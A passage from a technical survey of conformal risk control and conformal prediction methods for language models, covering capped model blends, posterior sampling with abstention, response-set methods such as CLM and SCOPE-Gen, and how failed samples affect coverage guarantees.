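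For example, suppose every prompt has one risky reply and one acceptable reply. The safe model gives the risky reply 2% of the time and the improved model 20%, so the likelihood ratios are 10 for the risky reply and about 0.82 for the acceptable one. With β = 2, the risky reply has weight min(0.20, 2 × 0.02) = 0.04 and the acceptable reply has weight min(0.80, 2 × 0.98) = 0.80. Dividing by their sum, 0.84, gives the risky reply a probability of 4.8%.

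| Cap β | Weight of risky reply | Weight of acceptable reply | Chance of risky reply | Average draws per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.016 | 0.784 | 2.0% | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 2.4% | 1.22 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 4.8% | 1.19 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 11.1% | 1.11 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 20.0% | 1.00 |

A small cap gives the safe model, and a large cap gives the improved model. A cap of 2 slightly more than doubles the safe model's risk, because the weights add up to less than 1 and dividing by their sum raises them.

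With three possible replies, the blend can be riskier than either model. Suppose the safe model refuses 90% of the time, gives a risky reply 5% of the time and gives a helpful one 5% of the time. The improved model refuses 10% of the time, gives the risky reply 10% of the time and gives the helpful one 80% of the time. At β = 2, all three weights are 0.1, so the blend gives the risky reply one time in three. With a limit of 12%, the search in step 4 stops at a cap of about 0.3, without finding that the improved model alone would have met the limit.

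#### Calibrating the cap

In the two-reply example, each labelled reply is weighted by the smaller of its likelihood ratio and β. As in ordinary conformal risk control, the calculation adds an imaginary reply with the largest possible loss, and here it also gives that reply the largest possible weight. Suppose 20 of 999 labelled replies are risky. At β = 2, these 20 and the imaginary reply have a total weight of 42, and the 979 acceptable replies have a total weight of 799. The estimated risk is 42/841, just under 5%, so a 5% limit gives a cap of about 2. The true risk is then 4.8%.

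A different calibration set would give a different cap. With 15 risky replies in the set, the cap would be about 2.6 and the true risk 6.2%; with 25, the cap would be 1.6 and the true risk 3.9%. The guarantee covers only the average risk over calibration sets.

The cap also limits harms that never appear among the labelled replies. Suppose the safe model gives a risky reply once in 10,000 times and the improved model gives it 20% of the time. The 999 labelled replies have a 90% chance of including no risky one, in which case calibration allows a cap of about 42. With that cap, the blend gives the risky reply only 0.5% of the time.

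Once deployed, the system doesn't need a scoring model, because it compares only probabilities. But it holds back every reply that is much more likely under the improved model than under the safe model, including helpful ones.

A chatbot operator can often take the simpler approach of generating replies with the improved model offline and having people label them before any customer sees one. Conformal policy control seems more valuable when testing is itself dangerous or expensive, such as when a laboratory has to make a molecule to find out whether it works.

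#### Two difficulties with chatbots

The sum of the weights, 0.84 in the example, can differ between prompts, but the procedure that Prinster and colleagues implement estimates a single value for a whole set of prompts. This suits a system that proposes designs and can leave some prompts unanswered, but a chatbot has to respond to every prompt.

The difference can be large. Suppose both models give the same acceptable replies to half the prompts. On the other half, the safe model gives a risky reply 2% of the time and the improved model 99% of the time. With β = 2, the weights on this second half are 0.04 for the risky reply and 0.01 for an acceptable one, so a chatbot that keeps drawing until a reply passes gives the risky reply 80% of the time, or 40% over all prompts. Using the same value of the sum for every prompt gives a risk of only 3.8%, because it counts the second half as if those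 prompts rarely received a reply. To avoid this error, a chatbot operator would have to estimate the sum separately for each calibration prompt, which requires extra samples from one of the models.

Long replies are also a problem, because likelihood ratios multiply across tokens. If the improved model is 5% more likely than the safe model to choose each of a reply's 200 tokens, the ratio for the whole reply is 1.05^200, or about 17,000. With a cap of 2, the system would keep that reply about once in every 8,600 times it drew it. The system can instead draw from the safe model and keep each reply with probability min(1, ratio/β). This takes β times as many draws on average, which is fewer only when β is below 1. Either way, the operator needs access to the probabilities that both models assign.

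### What the guarantee requires

Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss of the next response is at most

α + max(α, B − α)·ε.

B is the largest possible loss, and ε is the average relative change in the chosen cap when one example in the data replaces another. In the two-reply example, replacing an acceptable reply with a risky one lowers the cap by about 5%, from 2.00 to 1.91. If one replacement in twenty had this effect and the others had none, ε would be about 0.0025 and the bound would be 5.2%.

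The proof works without monotonicity because the blend changes smoothly with the cap β. A 1% change in β changes the probability of any reply by at most about 1%, whatever the loss, so the risk is stable if the choice of β is stable.

The theorem assumes exact weights, which are difficult to compute if the operator improves the model repeatedly. The data then come from a series of blends, each of which depends on earlier results, and computing the exact weights requires a sum over every possible order of the data. Prinster and colleagues instead treat the data as independent draws from a mixture of all past policies, and estimate the largest possible weight from a sample. The theorem does not cover these approximations. It also assumes the distribution of prompts stays the same.

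#### Losses that change with the setting

The same paper gives a result for ordinary settings, such as a filter threshold λ, where raising λ can increase or decrease a prompt's loss. The rule picks the most lenient setting for which the adjusted mean loss is within the limit at that setting and at every stricter one. This amounts to smoothing only the average loss curve, an approach previously guaranteed only in the limit of large samples.

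Prinster and colleagues show that in finite samples the expected loss is at most α + Kε. Here ε is the average change in λ when one example replaces another, and K limits how fast any prompt's loss can change with λ. The table with prompts A, B and C shows why some condition of this kind is necessary. There, the new rule picks the same settings as the standard one and fails in the same way, and replacing a single calibration prompt can change its choice from setting 1 to setting 3.

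*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* also derives guarantees from stability, but it defines stability by leaving an example out instead of replacing it. The setting can have several dimensions, such as a threshold and a temperature. However, the loss must depend on the setting, so the method doesn't directly cover a blend of models. Prinster and colleagues say neither paper's results include the other's. Their search is at least as cautious as the other paper's, and they consider their stability condition generally easier to meet.

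*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* estimates the size of the stability term by resampling the calibration data and repeating the calibration with and without each example. In an image classification test with 1,000 calibration images and a 10% limit on the error rate among answered cases, the estimate was 0.006, so the operator would calibrate to a limit of 9.4%. Such estimates have not yet been proven reliable. The paper's worst-case bound doesn't rely on an estimate but is much looser. With 1,000 independent examples and 101 candidate settings, it allows the risk to exceed the limit by about 7.5 percentage points.

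### Experiments on medical answers and sequence design

The only language experiment by Prinster and colleagues tested the threshold rule, not the capped blend. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered medical questions from the MedLFQA dataset, and GPT-4o split the answers into claims. A filter removed claims with low confidence scores, and the loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. Like the risk among answered prompts, this share can rise when a stricter filter removes mostly true claims.

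Over 25 random splits of the data, the average false share stayed at or below the limit for every limit tested. The rule kept at least as many true claims as either Learn Then Test or the older approach of replacing each prompt's loss with its highest loss at any stricter setting, and often many more.

The sequence-design experiment did test the capped blend. A language model with 14 million parameters wrote strings of 32 symbols for a task that imitates molecular design, rather than natural language. A string that broke the task's constraints was invalid and had a loss of 1. In each round, the researchers sampled strings from the model, evaluated them and trained the model further on the results. Without a cap, the share of invalid strings soon rose above 80%. The capped blend kept this share under control, and with limits above 60% it found slightly better strings than the uncapped model,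 probably because it wasted fewer evaluations on invalid ones.

In another experiment, the capped blend selected training data for regression models on three tabular datasets and kept violations at the 20% limit. None of these tests used chatbot replies, which can be far longer than 32 symbols and so can have much more extreme likelihood ratios.

### Sampling only high-scoring responses

Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, change the distribution of responses without a second version of the model. A scoring model rates how likely each sentence is to be correct, assuming that the earlier sentences are. The product of these ratings is the response's score. The system then samples from the language model's distribution restricted to responses that score at least τ. Statisticians call this a posterior distribution because it is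 conditional on the score.

Posterior sampling returns a complete response as the model wrote it, instead of deleting doubtful claims as Mohri and Hashimoto's method does. Deleting a sentence can leave a gap in an argument. But longer responses tend to score lower under posterior sampling, because the score is the product of the sentence ratings. Ten sentences rated 0.95 each give a score of about 0.60.

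For some prompts, the model may have almost no chance of writing a response that passes. Emmenegger and colleagues therefore add abstention as a possible response. It always passes, has a loss of 0, and has a fixed probability of 10% before the restriction.

#### Calibration and guarantee

For each calibration prompt, the operator draws 20 responses and has them scored and labelled. The abstention has weight 0.1 and each response has weight 0.9/20 = 0.045. Suppose 10 responses pass the threshold and 2 of these contain an error. The total weight that passes is 0.1 + 10 × 0.045 = 0.55, so the system abstains with probability 0.1/0.55 ≈ 18% and gives a wrong response with probability (2 × 0.045)/0.55 ≈ 16%.

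If a stricter threshold removes four correct responses and neither of the wrong ones, the risk rises to 0.09/0.37 = 24%. Emmenegger and colleagues restore monotonicity by replacing each prompt's risk at a given threshold with its highest risk at that threshold or any stricter one. This made little difference in their tests because the average over 20 responses was already close to monotone.

Conformal risk control then keeps the expected loss at or below α in finite samples. This guarantee covers a system that draws 20 new responses to each prompt and uses the same weights to pick at random among the abstention and the responses that pass. The system could instead make repeated attempts, each time abstaining with probability 10% and otherwise drawing one response, until it abstains or a response passes. The guarantee then holds only in the limit as the number of responses per calibration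 prompt grows.

#### Cost in extra samples

The version with the finite-sample guarantee always needs 20 responses per prompt, and the scoring model has to rate each one. Making one attempt at a time takes less computation. It needs about 1.6 draws from the language model on average if half the responses pass, and 9 before the system abstains if none pass. Calibrating either version with 632 prompts requires 12,640 scored and labelled responses.

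Emmenegger and colleagues also tested the version that needs less computation, with a maximum of 50 attempts. If no response to a prompt can pass, the chance of reaching this maximum is 0.9^50, or 0.5%, when the abstention probability is 10%, and about 60% when it is 1%. When they counted every prompt that reached the maximum as an error, the method exceeded strict limits at small abstention probabilities but met them at 10% and 20%. When the system abstained on these prompts instead, it stayed within the limit at every abstention probability tested.

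#### Results on biographies and mathematics

The experiments measured only factual accuracy and mathematical correctness. Llama 3.3 70B wrote biographies of 682 people and other entities from FActScore and answered 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. GPT-4o supplied the scores, and GPT-5.4 supplied the labels. Posterior sampling and deletion both met every target for the share of outputs without errors.

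On the mathematics problems, deletion left very many solutions incomplete once the target reached 60%. Posterior sampling lost complete solutions more slowly, and the solutions it gave were more often complete at higher targets.

The results for biographies were mixed. At high targets, GPT-5.4 rated biographies from posterior sampling as more complete and helpful than those from deletion if abstentions were excluded. With abstentions included, deletion had the higher average rating. Biographies from posterior sampling were also slightly more likely to contain errors, because the method met its overall target partly by abstaining.

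The theorem holds whatever the loss measures, so an operator could apply the method to toxicity or legal advice, with a standard refusal as the abstention. The method would then resemble the filter by Chen and colleagues, except that posterior sampling limits only the average harm of the responses that pass, not the harm of the worst one. The system therefore has to choose among them at random rather than send the most helpful one.

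## Building a set of responses that contains an acceptable one

An operator can also return several responses to one prompt and guarantee that at least one of them is acceptable. This helps when the recipient can recognise a good response more easily than write one, as a radiologist might with draft reports. It is also an easier standard for the model to meet, because only one of its responses has to be acceptable.

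Split conformal prediction builds its sets by testing every possible label, so a classifier with ten categories needs ten tests. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 texts of just 20 tokens, so no system can test them all. An infinite set of numbers can have a short description, such as "between 3 and 7". Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues point out in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) that a set of texts that pass a threshold has no such description. Methods for free text therefore build the set from responses that the model samples.

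### What a response set can promise

Suppose a passenger asks a rail company's chatbot, "My train was cancelled. What can I do?" The company offers either a refund or a place on the next train, and its chatbot must not give legal advice. A staff member has written the reference answer "You can claim a full refund." The model samples five responses.

| | Response | Acceptable | Same meaning as the reference |
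|---|---|---|---|
| A | Your ticket is valid on the next train. | Yes | No |
| B | You should sue the rail company. | No | No |
| C | You can claim a full refund on our website. | Yes | Yes |
| D | You can claim a full refund from our website. | Yes | Yes |
| E | You cannot claim a refund for this ticket. | No | No |

If an operator promises that a set will contain at least one acceptable response, a set of all five responses meets that promise because it includes A, C and D. It would not meet a promise to include only acceptable responses, because it also includes B and E. An operator could instead promise that the set will include the reference answer in some wording. The full set meets this promise, but a set with only A does not, even though A is acceptable.

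All these guarantees hold for a stated share of prompts. Adding a response can only raise the chance that a set contains an acceptable response or the reference answer, but it can only lower the chance that every response in the set is acceptable. Methods that guarantee every response is acceptable therefore remove responses, as Chen and colleagues' filter does to limit the harm of the worst candidate.

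*LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) provides a different kind of guarantee, because it sets its threshold from the scores of correct calibration responses. Such a threshold can make a correct response likely to stay in the set once the model has sampled it. It doesn't ensure that the model samples a correct response, or limit how many wrong ones stay.

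### Conformal Language Modeling

*Conformal Language Modeling* (CLM; Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for building a set of responses that includes at least one acceptable response. The method relies on an admission function, which returns 1 if a response to a given prompt is acceptable and 0 otherwise. The operator applies this function to responses in the calibration set. The function is usually unavailable after deployment, since it may require an expert's judgement or a reference answer.

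For each new prompt, the system builds a set as follows:

1. Sample a response from the language model.
2. Discard it if its quality score is below the quality threshold.
3. Discard it if its similarity to any response already in the set is above the similarity threshold.
4. Otherwise, add it to the set and compute a confidence score for the whole set. Stop if this score reaches the confidence threshold.
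5. If the system has not stopped, return to step 1, unless it has used up the sampling budget k.

Quach and colleagues score a response's quality by the probability that the model assigns to it, adjusted for length because longer texts have lower probabilities. They measure similarity with ROUGE-L, which ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. They try three measures of confidence in the set: the number of draws, the highest quality score in the set and the sum of the quality scores.

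Suppose the model samples the five responses in order from A to E. The quality threshold is 0.10, the similarity threshold is 0.70 and the confidence threshold is 1.00. The confidence score is the sum. The quality scores in this table are invented, but the similarities are the real ROUGE-L values.

| Response | Quality | Highest similarity to the set | Decision | Sum of quality scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
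| A | 0.35 | – | Add | 0.35 |
| B | 0.04 | – | Discard for low quality | 0.35 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.12 | Add | 0.75 |
| D | 0.38 | 0.89 | Discard as a duplicate of C | 0.75 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.47 | Add and stop | 1.05 |

The system returns A, C and E after five draws. The set counts as a success because it contains an acceptable response, even though E is false. With a confidence threshold of 0.30, the system would have stopped after A.

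If every draw were acceptable with the same known probability p, the operator could calculate how many draws were needed. With p = 0.3 and independent draws, nine draws bring the chance that none is acceptable below 5% (0.7⁹ ≈ 4%). In practice, p is unknown and differs between prompts. The confidence score lets the system stop early on easy prompts, and calibration accounts for the score's errors.

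#### Calibrating three thresholds together

The loss is 1 if a set contains no acceptable response and 0 otherwise. Conformal risk control can't be used to choose the thresholds, because there are three of them and raising any one may not always move the loss in the same direction. For example, raising the quality threshold may remove the only acceptable response, but it may also keep the system sampling long enough to find another.

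Quach and colleagues therefore use Learn Then Test. With 20 candidate values for each threshold, there are 8,000 combinations, and dividing δ among them would make every test extremely strict. They avoid this with Pareto testing, a method that Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues had developed earlier:

1. On one part of the calibration data, find the combinations that no other combination beats on both failure rate and cost.
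2. Order them from the most to the least likely to meet the risk limit.
3. On the rest of the data, test them in this order at the full level δ, and stop at the first one that does not pass.

With 999 prompts for the last step and α = δ = 0.05, a combination passes if at most 38 sets contain no acceptable response. This is the same binomial test as for the legal-advice filter.

The method then picks the passing combination with the lowest average penalty. The penalty is half the number of responses in the set plus half the share of draws made after the first acceptable response. In the example, the set has three responses and four of the five draws came after A, so the penalty is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.9.

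With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set, at least a fraction 1 − α of new prompts then receive a set containing an acceptable response. The proof assumes that prompts are drawn independently from one distribution. Quach and colleagues note that this excludes conversations in which each prompt depends on earlier ones.

Sometimes no combination of thresholds passes. If 20 draws include an acceptable response for only 80% of prompts, no choice of thresholds can bring the failure rate below 20%. The method then returns no thresholds, and the operator has to accept a higher limit on the failure rate, draw more responses, improve the model or give up on the task. The method can also return no thresholds if the calibration set is too small.

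#### Highlighting reliable sentences

A long response may be partly right, so Quach and colleagues also calibrate a confidence threshold for individual sentences. The system highlights every sentence above this threshold, and all the highlighted sentences are correct for at least a chosen share of prompts.

They calibrate this threshold on all 20 draws for each prompt. A set built from at most 20 draws contains no more sentences than the full 20 do, so the guarantee also covers the smaller set. The guarantees for sets and sentences hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

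### Results on reports, summaries and trivia

Quach and colleagues tested CLM on three tasks with models released in 2023 or earlier.

| Task | Dataset | Model | When a response is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reports | MIMIC-CXR | An image encoder with GPT-2 small | The CheXbert program assigns the same 14 labels as for the radiologist's report |
| News summaries | CNN/DM | T5-XL, with about 3 billion parameters | ROUGE-L similarity to a human summary is at least 0.35 |
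| Trivia questions | TriviaQA | LLaMA-13B | The answer exactly matches a reference, ignoring case, articles and punctuation |

The sampling budget was 20 and δ was 0.05. Over 100 random splits of the data, the average failure rate never exceeded the limit. The baseline draws a fixed number of responses and keeps them all. For trivia, sets based on the highest or summed quality score were on average less than half the size of the baseline's. For the longer texts, the baseline's sets were about as small, but stopping on the highest quality score wasted far fewer draws than the baseline or the summed score.

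In *Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering*, Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach (2024) repeated these tasks and compared CLM with their own method, SCOPE-Gen (unrelated to SCOPE, the method for pairwise comparisons). SCOPE-Gen first samples a set of responses, then removes similar ones and finally removes those of low quality. The final set contains an acceptable response only if sampling finds at least one and the two filters leave at least one in the set.

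The overall success rate is therefore the product of the success rates at each stage. With α = 0.3, Kladny and colleagues allow a failure rate of 24.8% for sampling and 3.5% for each of the two filters, which gives 0.752 × 0.965 × 0.965, or about 0.70. Each stage has only one threshold, so split conformal prediction can calibrate each threshold on a separate part of the data. Only the position of the first acceptable response matters, so an annotator can stop checking there, whereas CLM requires a verdict on every response up to the budget.

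The table gives averages over 300 calibrations with 600 prompts each and α = 0.3. "Checks" are the verdicts needed for each calibration prompt. In the molecule task, a model had to restore an atom missing from a drug-like compound, with at most 40 draws.

| Task | CLM: set size | SCOPE-Gen: set size | CLM: checks | SCOPE-Gen: checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray reports | 14.4 | 7.4 | 20.0 | 4.2 |
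| News summaries | 6.7 | 3.7 | 20.0 | 3.5 |
| Trivia questions | 2.0 | 1.2 | 6.6 | 2.9 |
| Molecules | 17.4 | 9.4 | 19.3 | 8.6 |

SCOPE-Gen needed fewer checks on every task. Its sets were smaller when both methods used the summed quality score, but not always when they used the highest score. Its guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over calibration sets.

For X-rays, neither method seems practical with this model. A radiologist would have to read about 14 reports with CLM, or 7 with SCOPE-Gen, and up to 30% of X-rays could still have no acceptable report. Kladny and colleagues had relaxed the admission function, requiring only an F1 score above 0.6 on the 14 labels, because exact agreement left too few acceptable reports. Even with this looser criterion, CLM found no valid thresholds in 24% of calibrations and SCOPE-Gen failed in 20%.

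Better models should need fewer samples, but the evidence so far comes from small models. In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, Azizi (2026) tested recent models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and measured set size by counting groups of answers with the same meaning. On TriviaQA, the sets contained 1.7 to 2.3 groups on average and included the reference answer for only 68% to 81% of questions, against a target of 90%. They fell short mainly because the model often produced no matching answer in 50 attempts.

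Sampling is also a poor choice when there are few possible answers. *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (2026) adapted CLM to the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. The adapted method was more likely to return an empty set, and a change meant to reduce this risk led to invalid sets. For such questions, an operator can test every option instead.

### When two responses count as one

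The system in the example discarded D because it repeats C almost word for word, but word overlap is not a reliable measure of similarity in meaning. "You can get all your money back online" means much the same as C, yet their ROUGE-L similarity is only 0.24, so the system would add it to the set. "You cannot claim a full refund on our website" means the opposite of C but has a similarity of 0.89. If the model sampled this false response first, the system would discard C as a duplicate.

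Such mistakes don't invalidate CLM's guarantee. Calibration runs the whole procedure, so it counts a set that loses its only acceptable response this way as a failure. A poor similarity measure only leads to larger sets, more draws or a failed calibration.

In Quach and colleagues' examples, calibration set the similarity threshold at 0.74 for X-ray reports and 0.87 for news summaries. Even with a risk limit of 70%, one set contained eight summaries of a story about part of a boat found off Oregon. Several were near-paraphrases of each other, so the size of this set is a poor measure of how many different answers were plausible under the model.

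#### Grouping responses by meaning

Other methods group responses by meaning and treat each group as one answer. Noorani and colleagues ask a language model, Llama 3 8B, whether two responses are equivalent. Azizi uses an encoder, a model that turns each text into a vector, and compares the directions of the vectors. The first response starts a group, and every other response with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it joins. The first remaining response starts the next group, and this repeats until every response is in a group. The prediction set then includes groups from largest to smallest, up to a cutoff set by calibration.

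The order of the responses can change the groups. Suppose response R has a similarity of 0.75 to both Q and S, but Q and S have a similarity of only 0.5 to each other. If Q comes first, Q and R form one group and S forms another. If R comes first, all three belong to one group.

The choice of encoder matters even more. Azizi regrouped the same Qwen3-8B answers with four encoders, keeping the threshold at 0.7. Azizi also used the encoder to help decide whether a group matched the reference answer.

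| Encoder | TriviaQA: reference included | TriviaQA: groups per set | PopQA: reference included | PopQA: groups per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 76.7% | 2.02 | 52.7% | 2.13 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 81.1% | 1.82 | 53.3% | 1.74 |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 93.3% | 1.28 | 72.7% | 1.65 |
| e5-large-v2 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |

The seemingly perfect result in the last row is meaningless because, at this threshold, the e5 encoder merges answers with different meanings into groups that Azizi calls degenerate. A set with one group can include every reference answer if almost any answer fits in that group.

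Here, grouping errors affect the guarantee itself, because the groups determine whether a set counts as including the reference answer. Azizi represents each group by its most frequent response, but a different member can make the group count as matching the reference answer. A user who sees only the representative might therefore see a wrong answer even though the set counts as a success.

No single similarity threshold suits every encoder and task. An operator could show people pairs of responses with similarities near a proposed threshold, ask whether each pair should count as one answer, and adjust the threshold before calibration. Their instructions should cover every property that matters. A polite reply and an insulting one may both tell a passenger how to claim a refund, but merging them would be a mistake if the chatbot must not insult customers.

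### Choosing one response from the set

The guarantee covers the set, but most users want one answer. Suppose 95% of sets contain an acceptable response, and each of those sets has four responses, only one of them acceptable. A response picked at random from a set is then acceptable only about 24% of the time.

Choosing the response with the highest quality score may do better, but the guarantee doesn't cover that choice either. Quach and colleagues give an example with two summaries of an article about hormone therapy for prostate cancer. The admission function accepts the summary with a score of 0.51 and rejects the one with 0.91.

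The same problem exists in classification. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*, a survey by Campos, Farinhas and colleagues (2024), describes "forced prediction", in which the system returns only the label with the highest p-value. The system can attach a confidence value, 1 minus the second-highest p-value. This value shows how clearly the label stands out, but it doesn't give the single label the coverage of the full set. It also requires a p-value for every other label, which a system cannot compute for free text.

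A set is most useful to someone who can tell good responses from bad ones. A programmer can run tests on several versions of a function, and a radiologist can compare draft reports with the image. The guarantee limits how often the set contains no acceptable response. They may still choose badly, since a wrong response may be more persuasive than the right one. The guarantee is also marginal, so small sets may fail more often than the stated rate, and a small set is not a sure sign that the model is reliable.

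If software must choose one response from the set, the operator should include the selection step in the system before calibrating it. The loss should then measure whether the chosen response is acceptable, so the methods for single responses apply.

### Admission functions for other properties

CLM's proof doesn't depend on what the admission function measures. An operator could accept only responses that parse as JSON, stay below 200 words or give no legal advice. But a refusal gives no legal advice, so under the last rule a set with one refusal and ten responses that give legal advice would still contain an acceptable response. The admission function should therefore require a response to both answer the question and follow the rule.

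Separate guarantees for these two requirements would not be enough, because a set could meet each requirement with a different response and still contain no acceptable one. For example, the set might contain only E, which gives no legal advice but is false, and a response that explains the refund correctly but also tells the passenger to sue.

Even a combined admission function doesn't protect users from the other members of the set. A passenger who reads all five responses also reads B. For toxicity or dangerous instructions, an operator should limit the harm of the worst member or filter every response before it enters the set. The guarantee of at least one acceptable response is better suited to properties that make a response usable, such as correctness or valid format.

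In the experiments by Quach and colleagues and by Kladny and colleagues, all the admission functions compare a response with a reference, so the results are not direct evidence about safety or tone. Kladny and colleagues leave tests with human experts to future work.

These comparisons can be crude. Two of the summaries about the boat both say that it may have come from the tsunami and that biologists see little threat to the environment, but the admission function accepts one and rejects the other because their wording differs slightly. In an X-ray example, it accepts a report that places scarring in the wrong lung, because CheXbert's labels don't distinguish left from right.

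An admission function can be graded instead of yes-or-no. *C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) uses a loss of 1 minus the highest ROUGE score of any response in the set. An operator could use 1 minus the highest helpfulness rating, which would limit how far the best response falls short on average.

Errors in an admission function matter most when it accepts bad responses. Quach and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if the function used in calibration is stricter than the operator's real standard, meaning it never accepts a response that the standard would reject. For example, requiring an exact match is usually stricter than requiring the right answer in any wording. A stricter function may make the sets larger than necessary.

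A scoring model will rarely be this strict, and the chance of at least one false acceptance grows with the size of the set. If the model wrongly accepts 2% of unacceptable responses and its errors are independent, a set of 20 unacceptable responses has a 33% chance of counting as a success. An operator who calibrates response sets with a scoring model should therefore set a high standard for acceptance, even if the model then rejects some good responses, and have people check a sample of the responses it accepted.

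## When no acceptable response is sampled

A response set can contain only responses sampled from the model, so if none of the samples for a prompt is acceptable, no threshold or selection rule can produce a set with an acceptable response. For a given model, population of prompts and sampling budget, the lowest error rate achievable by any method that always answers from its samples is therefore the share of prompts with no acceptable sample.

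### The floor in an example

Suppose each draw is acceptable with probability 0.5 for 90% of prompts and with probability 0.02 for the other 10%. If the draws are independent, the share of prompts with no acceptable response after k draws is

0.9 × 0.5^k + 0.1 × 0.98^k.

| Draws | Lowest achievable error | 10% limit | 5% limit | 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.9% | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
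| 10 | 8.3% | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| 20 | 6.7% | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| 50 | 3.6% | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |
| 100 | 1.3% | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |
| 200 | 0.2% | Possible | Possible | Possible |

After ten draws, nearly all the remaining error comes from the hard prompts. The floor falls below 5% after 35 draws and below 1% after 114. If the model could never produce an acceptable response to the hard prompts, the floor would stay at 10% however many responses were drawn.

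Average accuracy is a poor guide to how often no acceptable response is sampled. A single draw is acceptable 45.2% of the time on average, and if that rate applied to every prompt, 20 draws would almost always include an acceptable response.

The limits marked "possible" also assume that the set keeps every draw. With 20 draws, a 10% limit can be met only if the filter removes every acceptable response for at most 3.3% of prompts.

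### Calibrating only on successful prompts

Many conformal methods set their threshold from the score of an acceptable response to each calibration prompt. A prompt has no such score if none of its sampled responses is acceptable. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MiRD*, point to several earlier methods that discard these prompts or assume that they don't occur.

Discarding prompts with no acceptable draw makes the calibration set too easy. In the example with 20 draws, the hard prompts make up 10% of the population but only 3.6% of the prompts that remain. If the operator then picks a threshold that keeps an acceptable response for 95% of the remaining prompts, the overall failure rate is 6.7% + 0.05 × 93.3%, or 11.3%. That is more than twice the 5% the operator might report. The 5% holds only for new prompts with at least one acceptable draw, and after deployment the operator can't tell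 which prompts those are.

The simplest correction is to keep the failed prompts and give them an infinite score, as *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Wang, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) does. These prompts then rank last when the scores are sorted. If too many prompts fail, the threshold becomes infinite and the method returns every candidate, but the guarantee no longer holds.

### Estimating the floor first

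Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, estimate the minimum feasible risk before choosing a threshold. They draw a fixed number of responses to each of n calibration prompts, count the V prompts with no acceptable response, and use V/(n + 1) as the estimate. For any risk limit at or above this minimum, they use conformal risk control to choose the confidence a response needs to be included in the set.

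The formula gives a minimum that is slightly too low. Conformal risk control must also allow for a failure on the new prompt, so with V failures among n prompts, the limit must be at least (V + 1)/(n + 1). With 999 prompts and 67 failures, this raises the minimum only from 6.7% to 6.8%, but with 19 prompts and no failures, it raises it from 0% to 5%.

Li and colleagues tested this approach on six question-answering datasets, including medical and financial ones, using five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and 20 draws per question. Each dataset had about 4,000 questions, half of them used for calibration. Over 100 random splits, average coverage was close to or above the target when the limit was at least the estimated floor, and typically fell short when the limit was below it. Allowing more draws per question lowered the floor, but by less and less.

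An estimated floor can also be too low by chance. Suppose the true floor is 5.5% and the operator wants a 5% limit. About 23% of calibration sets with 999 prompts will contain 49 or fewer failures, so the limit will look feasible. The method will then return a threshold for a limit that no threshold can meet. The theorem by Li and colleagues does not cover this case because it treats the estimated floor as the true one. With an exact binomial bound at δ = 0.05, the limit would look feasible only if the set contained 38 or fewer failures, which would happen about 1% of the time here.

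### Separating sampling failures from selection failures

As with SCOPE-Gen, a set can fail at the sampling stage or at the filtering stage. If the first happens with probability s, and the second with probability f when sampling has succeeded, the total failure rate is

s + f(1 − s).

*SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) sets a separate limit for each part. It computes an exact binomial upper bound on the sampling failure rate for each possible number of draws, and chooses the smallest number for which the bound is at most α. In the example with 999 calibration prompts, δ = 0.05 and a 5% limit, this takes about 48 draws instead of 35, because the bound allows for an unlucky calibration set. If the bound is above α even at the maximum number of draws, the system abstains on every prompt.

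They then calibrate the filter with a second limit, β, using only the prompts where sampling succeeded, which is legitimate here because they count the sampling failures separately. The combined limit is α + β − αβ, or 9.75% if both limits are 5%. With those limits, five open models had average failure rates between 7.7% and 8.9% on TriviaQA.

According to the theorem, the combined limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets. This claim is too strong, because conformal risk control keeps the filter's failures below β only on average over calibration sets. An operator who wants the stronger guarantee could also use a binomial bound for the filter and divide δ between the two stages.

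#### A bound for a fixed budget

MiRD, the method by Hu and colleagues, draws a fixed number of responses and always returns a set. It estimates the sampling failure rate as (V + 1)/(n + 1). On average over calibration sets, this estimate is at least as large as the true rate, but the estimate from a single calibration set can easily be too low.

To calibrate its filter, MiRD scores the reference answer to every calibration question, even if the model never sampled it. The score is 1 minus the share of draws with the same meaning, so a reference answer that was never sampled scores 1. The filter's guarantee assumes more than ordinary exchangeability. Among new prompts where sampling succeeds, the score of the best acceptable draw must be exchangeable with the scores of all the calibration answers. This is doubtful, because the calibration scores include those from prompts where sampling failed.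 Hu and colleagues also argue more simply that the extra scores of 1 can only raise the threshold, so the filter keeps at least as much as it would if calibrated only on prompts where sampling succeeded.

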